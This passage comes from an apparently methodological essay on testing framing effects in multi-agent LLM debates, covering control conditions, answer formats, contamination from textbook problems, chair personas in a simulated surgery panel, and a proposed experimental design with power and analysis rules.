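Agents may also revise their answers without influence from their peers, as Hao and colleagues found. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) included two controls for this in debates among ten copies of small models. In one, agents received the same instruction to revise and their own previous answer, but no messages from other agents. In the other, they also read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as solo revision and was no more accurate.

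In a framing test, unrelated messages would show how much of a change comes from a longer prompt. This control is imperfect because, as Bertalanič and Fortuna note, coherent reasoning about another problem may contain useful methods. An agent that reads an unrelated calculation might be prompted to subtract 400 from 600.

### Who reads which wording

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when every agent receives the same prompt, their messages cannot add information about the right answer. Discussion may still help, because models do not work out everything that a prompt implies. In a group with mixed wordings, an agent can read the other description of the problem in another agent's message, whereas agents in a same-frame group must derive it themselves, so the two kinds of group test different abilities.

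A group split evenly between the wordings also needs a different measure, since its usual framing effect is zero by design. After the discussion, the experimenter can instead compare the private answers of members who read different wordings. Suppose 70% of the "saved" readers and 40% of the "die" readers choose the sure programme before talking, and 58% and 52% do afterwards. The gap falls from 30 points to 6. To test whether the agents have become less sensitive to wording, the experimenter could have them answer a new question alone, as with Yaniv's mixed groups of people, provided that the old discussion stays in their prompts.

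The software can also repeat a frame without the experimenter intending it. If it puts the original question into every prompt, a member reads "400 people will die" four times in a four-round debate, and a judge who sees the question before deciding reads the phrase too. If the software supplies the question only once, the members' descriptions may gradually replace it. A test report should therefore include the full prompt for each round.

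### Forced choices and missing answers

Forcing agents to choose, rather than letting them answer "uncertain", can change the measured framing effect. Suppose a panel recommends a treatment in 30% of runs under survival wording, advises against it in 20% and is uncertain in 50%. Under death wording, the figures are 25%, 50% and 25%. The framing effect is 5 points if measured by recommendations and 30 points if measured by advice against the treatment. If the panel had to choose, and its uncertain runs split evenly, the effect would be 17.5 points on either measure.

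Whether a test offers "uncertain" as an answer matters in practice, because 98.1% of the changes in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment involved that answer. A forced choice suits questions where the user must act, while an uncertain option suits those where the user can wait or ask for more information. When a group of models votes, the experimenter must also decide in advance whether an uncertain vote counts as an abstention.

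The wording of the question put to the models can also bias the result. Huang and Zhang asked for the same moral verdict as "was the action wrong?" and as "was the action acceptable?". When the user pressed the models, their answers shifted towards "no" in both cases, although "no" means opposite things in the two questions. If a test asked only whether the panel would adopt the sure programme, such a shift could look like a preference for the gamble. Asking about the sure programme in half of the runs and the gamble in the other half would largely cancel this bias.

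Researchers also need to count refusals separately for each frame. In Wang and Zhang's survival game, the true framing effect could be anywhere from about 58 to 75 points, depending on what the models that gave invalid answers would have chosen.

### Famous problems

The epidemic problem appears in textbooks and many articles, so a model may have learned both the problem and the usual result. This could increase the framing effect, if the model reproduces people's usual pattern of answers, or remove it, if the model uses the fact that the two wordings are equivalent.

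Tests of gpt-oss-120B in August 2026 suggest that the first possibility is real. The framing effect was 2 points when the prompt presented the textbook problem as a routine task and 62 points when it named the experiment. A newly invented scenario gave similar figures, 2 and 79 points, so memory of the original numbers cannot be the whole explanation. The model may have learned what usually happens in a framing experiment and acted accordingly. The tests used only one scenario of each kind, however, so the difference between 62 and 79 may not mean much.

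An agent that recognizes a famous test problem can affect the result more when the group discusses it. If each agent has a 20% chance of recalling the problem, there is a 74% chance that at least one of six will. That agent could tell the others that the wordings are equivalent, and the group would seem to have overcome the framing effect by reasoning. If the agents voted independently, recall would affect only about one vote in five. Discussion would therefore appear to reduce the framing effect, but the reduction would depend on the use of a famous question.

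Changing the numbers and the topic reduces this risk. Researchers can also search the transcripts for mentions of "Asian disease", Kahneman or framing effects, and analyse those discussions separately.

### Personas and the appearance of reliability

Personas can make a group's decisions more consistent by pushing nearly all of them in one direction. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, October 2026) simulated a spine surgery department of seven agents, most of them played by DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agents discussed 20 published cases in which worn vertebrae or discs compressed the spinal cord in the neck. A chair then decided whether to operate now, order more tests or choose another course.

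The researchers generated the case reports and risk assessments once and replayed them word for word in every run. Only the instructions to the chair and its deputy changed. The chair either had no persona or followed rules that made it consultative, autocratic or avoidant. Each version ran three times on each case.

| Chair | Runs with a decision to operate now | Cases where all three runs agreed | Agreement expected by chance |
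|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 57% | 50% | 25% |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 90% | 86% |

The last column is the sum of the cubes of each decision's share. For the autocratic chair, which operated in 93% of runs and ordered tests in the rest, it comes to 0.93³ + 0.07³, or about 81%. The autocratic and avoidant chairs agreed with themselves only about 4 points more often than expected by chance, compared with 25 points for the chair without a persona. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, did not rise either.

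One patient had a gait problem that might have come from the neck or from excess fluid in the brain. The chair without a persona reached three different conclusions in three runs. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation every time and never mentioned the fluid. The patient's real surgeons also performed that operation first, but his gait kept getting worse, and they later drained the fluid. A single case does not show which chair decides better, but the autocratic chair's consistency was not evidence that it had weighed both explanations.

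The personas mainly changed the timing of surgery. Under every persona, the chair still intended to operate in at least 88% of runs. When the personas described only character and left out rules of conduct, 57% of the autocratic effect and 76% of the avoidant effect remained. The effects on operating now had the same direction with a different model in charge and with reworded rules, though these checks covered only ten cases. The deputy's instructions changed along with the chair's, so the results measure the combined effect of both changes.

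Bai and colleagues did not vary the framing of the cases, but their results show how a persona could hide a framing effect. Suppose a change of wording moves the chair without a persona from 57% to 70%. The same shift in log-odds would move the autocratic chair only from 93% to 96%, and the avoidant one from 2% to 3.5%. A developer might conclude that both personas protect against framing, even though the wording shifts the log-odds just as much and changes fewer decisions only because these chairs start close to 100% or 0%.

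### A full specification

A sound test would begin with about 150 choices between two options, most of them newly written. Each choice needs exact numbers and two descriptions that both give the same outcomes in full. The prompt should state that a coin toss decided the wording, so that agents have no reason to infer anything from it. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that different answers are not evidence of failure if readers might legitimately understand the two phrasings differently. Zhang and colleagues used a program to check that the probabilities in each pair added up to 100%, and had two people review all 240 scenarios. Researchers could also show people both versions side by side and discard any pair whose outcomes they consider different.

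A framing test should present every topic in both frames, with two phrasings of each frame and the options in random order. It should also include a separate set of control items, such as the version in which the sure programme saves only 5 people, to check that decisions change when the outcomes change.

The main conditions would use six copies of one model, with no personas. The copies would answer at the same time, and the software would list their messages in random order. The whole experiment should then be repeated with other models, including recent ones.

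| Condition | What an agent reads before its final answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | The question | That answer |
| Independent vote | The question | Majority of six |
| Solo revision | The question and its own earlier answer | Majority of six |
| Unrelated messages | The same, plus messages about another problem | Majority of six |
| Discussion, one frame | The same, plus messages from agents who read its wording | Majority of six |
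| Discussion, split frames | The same, but three of the six agents read the other wording | Majority of six |

Solo revision and both kinds of discussion would last four rounds, and a coin toss would settle ties. Separate experiments, each with its own baseline, can later test personas, judges and speaking in turn.

Running each of 150 items ten times per frame, five times on each phrasing, gives 1,500 runs in each cell. If the change in the framing effect varies between items by about 20 points, this is enough to detect an average change of 10 points. If there is no change, it also gives about an 80% chance of ruling out one that large. The one-frame discussions alone take 3,000 runs and 72,000 answers.

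The main measure is the framing effect in one-frame discussions minus the effect in the independent vote. Comparing discussion with solo revision shows whether the peers' messages caused the change. The experimenter should also report the excess flip rate, invalid answers by frame, and every agent's answer in every round. Averages over agents can stay the same while the group's decisions change. In Choi and colleagues' debates among copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the average agent's accuracy on medical questions was 80% in both the first and fifth rounds.

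Measures of the discussion itself can help to explain a result. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, calculate four from the agents' positions in each round, without needing a correct answer:

- Engagement is how much agents change their positions, weighted by the quality of their reasons.
- Responsiveness is how often agents move towards the rest of the group.
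- Influence asymmetry is 0 if all agents attract others equally and 1 if a single agent attracts all the movement.
- Balance is low if most of the convergence happens in one round or if disagreement keeps rising and falling.

Another language model scores the quality of the reasons, and the frame could bias its scores too. A framing test should also record the round in which an agent first restates the problem in the other frame's terms, and whether any votes change afterwards.

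Replaying messages, as Bai and colleagues did, can show how the frame affects agents' choices. New agents would read the question in one frame, along with a recorded discussion that began from either the same frame or the other one. If their choices match the frame of the discussion, the frame works mainly through what agents tell one another. If their choices match the frame of the question, each agent is responding to the wording directly.

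Before the main runs, the experimenter should commit to a written analysis plan and test it on cases with known answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes two such checks. A null test compares two samples from the same condition and should find no difference. A positive control contains a known effect, such as an instruction to favour the gamble under one wording, and the analysis should detect it.

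The analysis would then resample whole items to get a 95% interval for the main measure, in percentage points and in log-odds. The verdict could follow a rule based on Chandramouli and Gernand's labels for framing effects. Discussion amplifies the effect if the change is at least 10 points and the interval lies above zero on both scales, and dampens it if the change is at least 10 points in the opposite direction and the interval lies below zero on both scales. If the whole interval lies within 10 points of zero, discussion makes no important difference to how often the wording changes a decision. Any other result is inconclusive, including one where the two scales disagree.
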